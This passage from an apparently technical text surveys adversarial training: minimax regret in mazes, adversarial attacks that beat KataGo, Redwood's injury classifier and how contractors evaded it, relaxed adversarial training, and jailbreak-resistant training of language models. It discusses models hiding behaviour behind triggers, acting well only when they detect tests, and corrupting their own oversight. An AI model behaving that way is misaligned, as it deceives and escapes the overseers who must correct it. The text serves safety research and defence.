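A policy π is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let V(π; θ) be the average return (total reward, with later rewards counting for less) that it earns in maze θ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its regret there, G(π; θ), is the best achievable return minus V(π; θ). Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of mazes. Minimax expected regret, which applies to mazes the criterion that Agarwal and Zhang applied to groups of data, is

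$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big],$$

where Λ can be any distribution over the available mazes, called the level space.

A maze separates the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. Separating mazes make up a share α of the training distribution and β of the deployment distribution. In all other mazes, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy within ε of it.

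Their theorem on standard training states that if α ≤ ε, then some policy within ε of the best average training return is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every maze, even where that sacrifices the true goal. This policy loses at most 1 in mazes where the two goals separate and nothing in the others, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the allowed ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes.

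Their theorem on minimax expected regret states that a policy within ε of the optimum loses at most ε under any distribution over the level space:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\Lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda}\big[G(\pi';\theta)\big]+\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon.$$

The guarantees in the first section use the first inequality, here with regret as the loss, and the second inequality is the definition of the slack. The final equality holds because the agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy can use the best behaviour for each maze and have no regret in any of them.

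Suppose that the slack ε is 0.02, separating mazes make up 1% of the training distribution, and running to the corner loses 0.9 in each of them. The corner policy then loses only 0.009 on average in training, so the standard objective permits it. If every maze in deployment separates the goals, the policy loses 0.9. Under minimax regret, the opponent can choose a separating maze every time, so the policy's regret is 45 times ε and it fails the criterion. A policy that meets the criterion loses at most 0.02 on average, whatever the mix of mazes. The standard objective would rule out the corner policy only if separating mazes made up more than 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2%, of the training distribution.

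The contrast between the two theorems is weaker than it looks. The theorem on standard training shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that training will produce it. The theorem on minimax regret assumes most of what it concludes, since any policy that meets its condition already loses at most ε in every maze. It does not show that any training method can find such a policy, which is the hard part. The bound also loosens if the opponent is imperfect. If the opponent finds only distributions whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the policy could lose 0.07 in deployment.

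Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the training system can generate separating mazes, for example with a simulator, and that the reward in those mazes is correct. They acknowledge that designers may specify rewards wrongly in exactly these rare cases. If the reward function rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, minimax regret would train it to run there more reliably.

An agent trained to maximise its worst-case return, rather than minimise its worst-case regret, also lacks the protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can learn the wrong goal if even the best achievable return is low in some mazes, as in the first section's maze with no exit.

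### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three computer-generated worlds, which the agent observes as a 15 × 15 grid. Cheese in the Corner is the example above. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze contains cheese and a dish, usually in the same place, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting. The separating mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting more than 3 keys wastes time.

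The comparison method, domain randomisation, trains the agent on fresh mazes drawn at random from a fixed mixture. The other methods belong to unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and co-authors introduced in 2020. In this approach, an opponent keeps changing the training mazes to raise the agent's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two such opponents:

- *Robust prioritised level replay* keeps a store of mazes. It alternates between drawing new mazes to estimate the agent's regret in them and training the agent on mazes from the store, and it keeps those with the highest regret. It can only replay mazes that random sampling has already produced.
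- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes random edits to stored mazes, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary maze into a separating one.

Each opponent used either an exact calculation of regret or an estimate. For the exact calculation, a graph algorithm found the best possible return in each maze. Separating mazes made up between 0.001% and 10% of the underlying mixture, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Each trained agent was then tested on 256 separating mazes.

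With domain randomisation, agents learned the wrong goal unless separating mazes made up at least about 10% of the mixture in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These agents were still skilled, earning high returns in ordinary mazes and reaching the proxy goal in separating ones. Training for much longer helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and co-authors had earlier found that 2% was enough in a platform game, so the threshold depends on the task.

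The opponents needed far fewer separating mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, all the opponents produced agents that sought the cheese when separating mazes made up 1% of the mixture. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in a separating maze, so once such a maze turns up, the opponent stores it and trains the agent on it repeatedly.

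When the training mixture contained no separating mazes, the opponent had none to store. In a further experiment with such a mixture, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create separating mazes, and ACCEL could then prevent the failure. The opponent's ability to construct these mazes therefore mattered more than the original training data.

They also moved the cheese to 122 different positions in a maze with a fixed layout. Agents trained by weaker methods went to the cheese in only some positions, and the range of successful positions grew with the strength of the method or the share of separating mazes. This result comes from one trained agent per setting, but it suggests that an agent can learn the right goal for only part of the level space.

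### When estimated regret misleads the opponent

Regret can be calculated exactly here only because these mazes are small enough to solve. In most tasks nobody knows the best achievable return, so the opponent has to estimate regret. The estimate in these experiments is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a maze minus its current average return there.

In Keys and Chests, this estimate sometimes favoured the wrong mazes. Suppose the best possible return in a separating maze is 1.0, but the agent collects keys first and earns 0.30 on average, with 0.35 on its luckiest attempt. Its true regret is 0.70, but its estimated regret is only 0.05. In an ordinary maze with many chests, the agent might earn 0.70 on average and 0.90 on its luckiest attempt, for an estimated regret of 0.20. With these invented figures, the opponent would choose the ordinary maze.

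ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in this world than domain randomisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's extra flexibility hurt it by giving the opponent more ways to follow a biased estimate. The estimate is least accurate where the agent has never found the right behaviour, so it can miss the agent's most firmly established mistakes. They propose training a separate agent to estimate the best return, or using a network's predictions of future rewards. Both remedies depend on another learned model being accurate in the separating mazes.

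### Regret that no agent can avoid

Even when regret is calculated exactly, minimax regret can stop an agent from learning if the agent cannot observe everything it needs. Beukman, Coward and colleagues call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Their example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The best policy is to choose each side with equal probability, which earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1 in both mazes.

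The agent can also face ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 and failing earns 0. Its regret there cannot exceed 0.9, so an opponent that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. An agent can therefore fail every ordinary maze and still achieve minimax regret. The minimax value allows poor performance on these easier inputs, and training never corrects it because it never presents them.

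This also limits the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. If the agent can't see the whole maze, the bound has to include the regret that no single policy can avoid. In this example the bound would be 1 + ε, which is more than the agent could lose in an ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving a sequence of games, starting with the usual minimax regret game. They then fix the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the mazes its opponent chose, remove those mazes, and solve a new minimax regret game over the rest. They repeat this until no mazes are left. An agent in an ordinary maze can tell that it isn't in a T-maze, so its behaviour there can still improve.

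Each round provably preserves the agent's regret in the mazes already removed and never raises its worst-case regret in the others. The agent can always keep its previous policy, so its best policy in the new round cannot be worse. The resulting policy may not have the lowest possible regret in the remaining mazes, because the behaviour fixed in the removed mazes may restrict what the agent can do in the others.

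Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this sequence with several stores of mazes. They compared it with prioritised level replay in a game with 64 levers, where the one correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The opponent can hide which lever is correct, but this makes both rewards ten times larger. Random guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, while the greatest possible regret when the answer is visible is 2. An agent could therefore achieve minimax regret even if it pulled a wrong lever when it could see the correct one. When the answer was hidden, both methods guessed correctly about once in 64 attempts. When it was visible, ReMiDi always succeeded, but prioritised level replay failed because it had almost never trained on such cases.

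ReMiDi also did better on ordinary mazes and on four simulated robots. For a four-legged robot, its average score after training was 257, compared with −50 for replay. But Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain unavoidable regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Using ReMiDi also requires checking whether a given sequence of observations could have occurred in the earlier mazes, which is often impractical. Their theorems all assume that training reaches an equilibrium.

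They say stagnation is rare partly because current estimates of regret are inaccurate. Better estimates would fix the failure in Keys and Chests, but could also make an opponent concentrate more on situations where the agent cannot improve. Improving the estimates is therefore safe only if the method also separates avoidable from unavoidable regret.

### Self-play and the ring attack

The opponent in the mazes arranges the agent's surroundings, while the opponent in Go is another player. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs learn mainly by self-play, in which copies of the same program play each other. Idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium. A player at equilibrium would win at least half its games against any opponent if they alternate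 colours.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how far self-play falls short in practice. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

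Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its parameters. The new network started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions with more search.

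The first successful opponent exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with KataGo behind. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

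When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program, the opponent learned to exploit a deeper weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Training this opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

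The opponent beat KataGo despite playing Go poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

Other networks had the same weakness. Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but surprising for an opponent that loses to amateurs. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the opponent's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

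### Retrained programs against new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against networks trained this way, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the attack. Each gain in win rate took more computation than it had against undefended networks, so they thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation.

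In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks that had received over twice as much of this training, along with two other defences. They trained new opponents against each defended program. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | New opponent | Visits per move by the defended program | Opponent's win rate |
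|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against trained opponents | Final opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
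| Nine rounds against trained opponents | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against trained opponents | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates can be compared only at the same number of visits, and even then the opponents had different amounts of training. A win rate below 50% does not by itself prove that the defended program is not at equilibrium, but it is still a poor result against an opponent that follows a weak general strategy.

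In the gift attack, the opponent instead set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave it two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network's input marked the moves that the rule forbids. Training the attack took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a retrained ring attack to the training data, but another version of the ring attack beat the May 2024 network in most games.

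The nine-round defence came closest to the min-max procedure. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. Tseng and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the improved defender. At 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to beat the opponent it trained against in more than 95% of games. With enough search, the final defender also beat all the earlier opponents.

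However, the last opponent, trained against the final defender, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new opponent that had never played the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% of the defender's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. They estimate that undefended KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The new opponent's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits and further training did not raise it, so the defence did make attacks harder when the program could search deeply. But at 256 visits, the new opponent learned to beat the defender faster than the original one had learned to beat undefended KataGo.

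All the opponents in the nine-round series attacked rings, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players see little difference between these variations and find them about equally easy to defend against. The network apparently learned defences against particular kinds of ring without learning a general rule.

KataGo's developer had proposed that its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, learned a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. To test whether the architecture was the cause, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained ring attack still won 78% of games against it, and the original attack,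 which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits. This rules out convolution as the only cause, but they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, announced in 2026 that the KataGo project had released transformer-based networks, which gave significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed. The announcement did not cover the networks' resistance to opponents trained to beat them. Given the earlier transformer's results, neither the new architecture nor its greater strength is good evidence that the ring attack no longer works.

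### Coverage in the mazes and in Go

The rules of Go permit ring-shaped groups, so KataGo's self-play opponent could always have produced the positions where KataGo fails, but it rarely did. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equally strong copy with the same reasoning may discourage exploration. A copy that misevaluates a ring in the same way estimates no benefit from attacking it, so the games rarely expose the mistake. In the terms of the first section, these positions belong to the uncertainty set, but the inner maximisation does not find them.

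In the maze experiments, coverage failed for a different reason when the mixture contained no separating mazes and the edits could not create any. Changing the permitted edits fixed this. With exact regret, the maze opponent could also recognise a mistake from a single maze by comparing the agent's return with the best possible one, which a Go opponent usually cannot do. Nobody can calculate the best result from most Go positions, so someone usually has to learn how to exploit a mistake before it becomes visible. Keys and Chests with estimated regret is closer to Go, and there the more flexible opponent did worse than random sampling.

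Variety in the training cases may matter as much as reaching the first failure. A store of mazes can hold many arrangements of walls and cheese, while each Go opponent tended to settle on one form of attack. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend faster ways to generate varied attacks, or training against a population of different strategies. They think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Their results don't show how large that collection would need to be.

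## Adversarial search for rare failures

Random tests would probably have missed KataGo's weakness with rings, which researchers found only by training an opponent to beat it. Some AI safety researchers propose using adversarial training in the same way against failures that are far more serious than losing a game and too rare to appear in a practical number of random tests.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe the goal as good average performance without a single catastrophic failure in deployment. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophic output when they examine it, but cannot examine every output. People might check tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the deployed system produces hundreds of millions. This assumption sets aside the problem of how to tell good outputs from bad ones. In a 2022 interview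 on the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits the researcher Paul Christiano with dividing the alignment problem this way.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a model fails on a share p of its inputs. The probability that n independent random tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), so a tester needs about 3/p tests to see at least one failure with 95% probability. That is about 3 million tests if one input in a million causes a failure, but about 300 if an adversary can choose inputs so that one in 100 does.

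If 30,000 random outputs contain no failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. At that rate, a deployment with 300 million outputs would produce 30,000 failures.

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, does a similar calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n steps without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is

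$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million clean steps, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since most models probably fail less often than it implies. But the formula relies on the assumption that later steps come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which is optimistic.

### The importance-sampling argument

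A June 2022 post listed in LessWrong's *Adversarial Training*, an index of forum posts, justifies training on bad cases as a form of importance sampling. The training loss should estimate as precisely as possible how much people would approve of the model. Their approval depends heavily on whether the model ever acts catastrophically, and episodes in which it might do something terrible provide much more information about that than random episodes, which provide almost none.

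Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. If h(x) is the harm the model does on input x, P₀ the training distribution and A the opponent's distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[h(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{A}\!\left[\frac{P_0(x)}{A(x)}\,h(x)\right],$$

provided that A gives some probability to every harmful input that P₀ can produce. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the opponent makes every failure 10,000 times as likely. Each failure it finds then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. With 10,000 tests, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 10% of the rate. Random testing would need 100 million tests for the same precision.

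Adversarial training usually omits the importance weights that would scale the failures it finds down to their natural frequency. The model therefore minimises its average loss under the adversary's distribution, so rare disasters influence training more than they would under the original distribution.

The argument for searching for rare failures depends on bad outcomes having a long tail. If the worst thing a model could do were only slightly worse than its typical behaviour, finding it would help little. The same reasoning applies to a long tail of good outcomes. An AI system might be able to warn people about a security flaw, or about an input that would make another system act catastrophically. Such a warning could be nearly as valuable as a catastrophe is harmful, which is a reason to search for situations where the model could give one and train it to do so.

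### What a clean search proves

Let F be the set of inputs on which the model fails, and Q the deployment distribution. For distributions over a finite list of inputs, the failure rate in deployment is

$$Q(F)=\sum_{x\in F}\frac{Q(x)}{A(x)}\,A(x)\;\le\;\max_x\frac{Q(x)}{A(x)}\;\times\;A(F).$$

The failure rate in deployment is at most the failure rate under the opponent's distribution times the largest ratio of an input's probability in deployment to its probability under the opponent's distribution. The same bound holds for continuous inputs, with densities in place of probabilities.

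A tester can cap this ratio for the training distribution by drawing half the test inputs from ordinary data and half from the opponent. Every ordinary input is then at least half as likely under the mixture as under P₀, so the ratio never exceeds 2. If one in 100 of the opponent's inputs causes a failure, the tester needs only about 600 tests instead of 300 to find one. If reweighting makes some ordinary inputs more common, the cap rises by the same factor. In the wildlife survey where night photographs became six times as common, the ratio is at most 12.

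Even with a cap of 2, a few hundred adversarial tests can prove that a model fails but give only weak evidence against very rare failures. After 300 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% under the mixture, and so below 2% on ordinary inputs. To conclude from the same tests that the rate on ordinary inputs is below one in a million, the tester would have to know that the opponent makes every possible failure at least 10,000 times as likely as it is on ordinary inputs. Nobody can know that about failures that nobody has found, so the tester must either make a strong assumption about the opponent or run far more tests.

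The bound disappears where the deployment distribution includes inputs that the search could not produce, because the density ratio there is infinite. For any cap r, the failure rate satisfies

$$Q(F)\;\le\;r\,A(F)+Q\big(\text{inputs where the ratio exceeds }r\big).$$

Suppose r is 10, the failure rate under the opponent's distribution is one in a million, and 0.1% of deployment inputs exceed the cap. The first term is 0.001% and the second is 0.1%. More tests from the same opponent reduce only the first term.

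Deployment can easily uncover failures that the search missed, because it lasts longer and covers more situations. If finding the Nth kind of failure takes 2^N seconds, a one-year search reaches the 24th kind. A thousand copies of the deployed system running for a year could encounter ten more kinds.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Some inputs that cause failures are too hard for an opponent to find. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two prime factors, which nobody has published. Christiano imagines a model that acts unacceptably only when its input contains those factors. The model can check two proposed factors with one multiplication, but an opponent would have to factor the number to produce such an input. If someone eventually publishes the factors, they could appear in the model's input during deployment. Something more ordinary, such as a date later than the model's training,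 might also trigger unacceptable behavior.

Christiano's proposal, relaxed adversarial training, makes the opponent's task easier by letting it describe a class of situations rather than produce a specific input. An example of such a description, called a pseudo-input, is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would act unacceptably in a situation of that kind, and training penalises the model if it would. Unacceptable behaviour means something like deliberate deception, not honest mistakes.

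Christiano sets two requirements. It must be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and the opponent must be able to find a description on which the model misbehaves, if one exists. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because they assume the bad behaviour and no model could pass.

Hubinger replaces this restriction with a probability. For a description α, the penalty is

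$$\Pr(x\text{ fits }\alpha)\;\times\;\Pr(\text{unacceptable behaviour on }x\mid x\text{ fits }\alpha),$$

where x is a deployment input and the overseer estimates both factors. If one deployment input in 100 million will contain the factors of RSA-2048 and the model would misbehave on 90% of those, the penalty is 9 × 10⁻⁹. That would still mean about nine failures in a billion inputs. In principle, training can reduce the penalty without anyone factoring the number. With correct estimates, the penalty equals the total probability of unacceptable behaviour if the description covers every such case. Otherwise it is too low.

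Hubinger lists four conditions for this to give a guarantee:

1. If the overseer puts the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment below ε, the true probability is below ε.
2. For every model whose true probability exceeds ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The opponent can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find a good model without too much difficulty, and the overseer can become confident that the model's probability is below ε.

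The first condition alone gives the guarantee for any model the overseer approves. The other three concern whether training can produce such a model. As with the theorem on minimax regret in mazes, most of the difficulty lies in meeting the assumptions. The overseer needs correct probabilities for the deployment distribution, including for inputs it cannot sample.

Hubinger suggests this might be feasible because features a model cannot detect should not affect whether it misbehaves, so the overseer only has to consider the features it can detect. This argument works better for deliberate misbehaviour than for accidents. For example, the digit networks that lost their robustness on slightly paler images did not need to recognise a trigger.

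An overseer that distrusts any model it cannot understand makes the second and third conditions easier to meet, because the opponent only has to point to a plausible failure. But it makes the fourth harder, because even a good model must be transparent enough for the overseer to trust it. Hubinger considers the fourth condition the most critical and concludes that the proposal has little chance of working without much better tools for understanding models.

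The overseer is also a potential weak point. In Hubinger's version it is an amplified form of the model, for example a person who can consult the model, so a misaligned model could corrupt its own oversight. He suggests using an older, trusted version to check newer ones. If a check found a problem, engineers would identify the training step that introduced it and retrain from just before that step. Training against the overseer's judgement could also favour models that merely look acceptable to it. That judgement may need to be reliable only until a model becomes capable of deception, but engineers would then have to catch any problem before that point.

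### Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* develops the same idea more mathematically. It treats the opponent as a process that generates inputs and tries to estimate the probability that this process causes a catastrophe, even if no sampled input ever does. One method starts with a normal distribution over inputs, calculates how each layer of the network changes the distribution's mean and covariance, and uses the result at the last layer to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output.

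Suppose the model's final score has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a score above 5 means catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain no such score. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the standard deviation. If the true value is 1.1 rather than 1, the probability is nearly ten times as high.

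Dependence between features matters even more. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. The probability of a catastrophic action is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but could be as high as 1% if they share a single cause.

Such estimates could expose a deceptive model, one that behaves well whenever it classifies an input as a test. Such a model would occasionally misclassify a test input as real use, so it should have a higher failure probability than a harmless model, even if both pass every test. The Alignment Research Center reports that its methods have not outperformed importance sampling so far. The estimates also depend on the chosen input distribution, so the density-ratio bound still applies when deployment differs from it.

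### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler and his co-authors at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the basic proposal on a deliberately simple task. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A second network, the classifier, scored each continuation for injury and rejected those that scored above a threshold. A continuation that introduced an injury but passed the classifier counted as a catastrophic failure.

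The baseline classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled snippets from fan fiction, each a story excerpt with its continuation. The researchers then ran three kinds of attack. First, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still scored as safe. Finally, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. After each attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far, keeping the total number of snippets constant.

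They tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that no opponent had chosen, of which 2,447 were injurious.

| Classifier | Adversarial examples added at this stage | Injurious snippets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 2 |
| With manual attacks | 1,492 | 3 |
| With paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 2 |

The miss rate was already about 0.08% before any adversarial training. With two misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the rate. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to a very strict threshold, which rejected snippets with injury scores above about 0.2%. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets but hardly affected the quality of the accepted continuations.

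Adversarial training made failures harder to find. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also resisted most attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not removed.

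The remaining failures also seemed milder, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they used different tactics.

In September 2022, Redwood wrote that its first announcement had been too positive. Redwood had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. But random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate. In about 40 minutes, one researcher constructed a continuation in which a character explicitly dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

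The classifier was too small a network to learn its adversarial examples well. With a threshold of 50%, it labelled over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious. Redwood also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of its opponents' writing. If so, it resembled the Go programs that learned to resist particular forms of the ring attack.

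Redwood thought better choices might have improved the outcome, so it did not consider the project a clear negative result. Contractors had aimed for the lowest possible injury score, which rewarded borderline cases, and many reused simple tactics. The researchers had updated the classifier only once during the final attack. The task also mixed two kinds of failure, since a classifier can miss an injury because it does not understand the story. Redwood recommended studying catastrophes that take skill to cause, which a capable model could avoid by not attempting them.

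### Wider search and access to internals

Supporters of adversarial training reply that these results show the limits of particular opponents, and that better ones would find more failures. Redwood's experiment gives this some support, because the tool cut the time to find a failure by more than a third and the researchers' own tactics exposed failures that the contractors had missed. Frequent retraining would stop old tactics from working and push opponents towards new ones.

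The density-ratio bound shows how much a variety of opponents can help. If a tester draws inputs equally from ten opponents, each opponent's inputs are at least a tenth as likely under the mixture as under that opponent alone. The failure rate in a deployment that matches any one of the opponents, or any blend of them, is therefore at most ten times the rate under the mixture, but there is no bound for a deployment unlike all ten. Adding opponents extends the bound to more deployments but also loosens it.

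Hidden behaviour is the hardest case for a search over inputs. Adversarial training has failed to remove it from language models that researchers built to show it only in response to a trigger.

Access to a model's internals could help because the opponent would not have to guess the trigger. Christiano argues that a part of a network can become capable only if it does something during training. A skilled but harmful action in deployment should therefore rely on parts of the network that also run on training inputs, where an overseer could examine them. The overseer might discover that the model's good behaviour depends on some condition without producing an input that violates that condition.

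This argument is about what good tools could achieve, and Christiano warns against relying too heavily on imperfect ones. If engineers repeatedly train away every failure their tools reveal, they may remove only the failures they can understand. He recommends that engineers who have any doubt about their tools treat a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

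## Language models trained against attacks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training applies the min-max idea by having an opponent search for jailbreaks and training the model to refuse them.

### The objective for text

An image classifier should keep its answer when an opponent alters the picture slightly. For language models, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) instead treats prompts as triggers and requires that the model never produce harmful content, whichever prompt it receives. An altered prompt therefore need not keep its original meaning.

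The training data pair each harmful request x with a harmful answer y_h and a refusal y_r. If p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt x, a common form of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_h|x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y_r|x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\log p_\theta(y_h|x+\delta).$$

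The opponent picks the alteration δ* that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first two terms then make that answer less likely and the refusal more likely, while the last term keeps the model useful in ordinary conversation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) credits this design to Mazeika and co-authors, who found that without the last term a model could end up refusing every prompt.

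This objective differs slightly from the min-max objective in the first section because the opponent maximises only the first term, while the model minimises the whole sum. Even a perfect search would therefore bound only the probability of one particular harmful answer, and the model could still give the same information in other words.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a vector of numbers called its embedding. Opponents can act at several points in this process:

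| What the opponent changes | What the uncertainty set contains |
|---|---|
| Text after the request | Every string of a fixed number of tokens |
| Wording of the request | Every rewording that keeps its intent |
| Embeddings | Every sequence of vectors within a distance ε of the prompt's own, token by token |
| Internal activations | Every state of a chosen hidden layer within a set distance of the original |
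| The whole prompt, through a second model | Every prompt that the attacker model can generate |

Sets of real text are hard to search because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and an opponent cannot move gradually from one token to another. The first method that made language models more robust to a range of attacks used a search that needed hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to find a single attack.

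Xhonneux and colleagues moved the search to the embeddings, where they could follow gradients as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels. They let each vector move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length and ran ten search steps. Finding one attack took about 1/128 of the earlier method's computation, and a whole training run took about 1/299.

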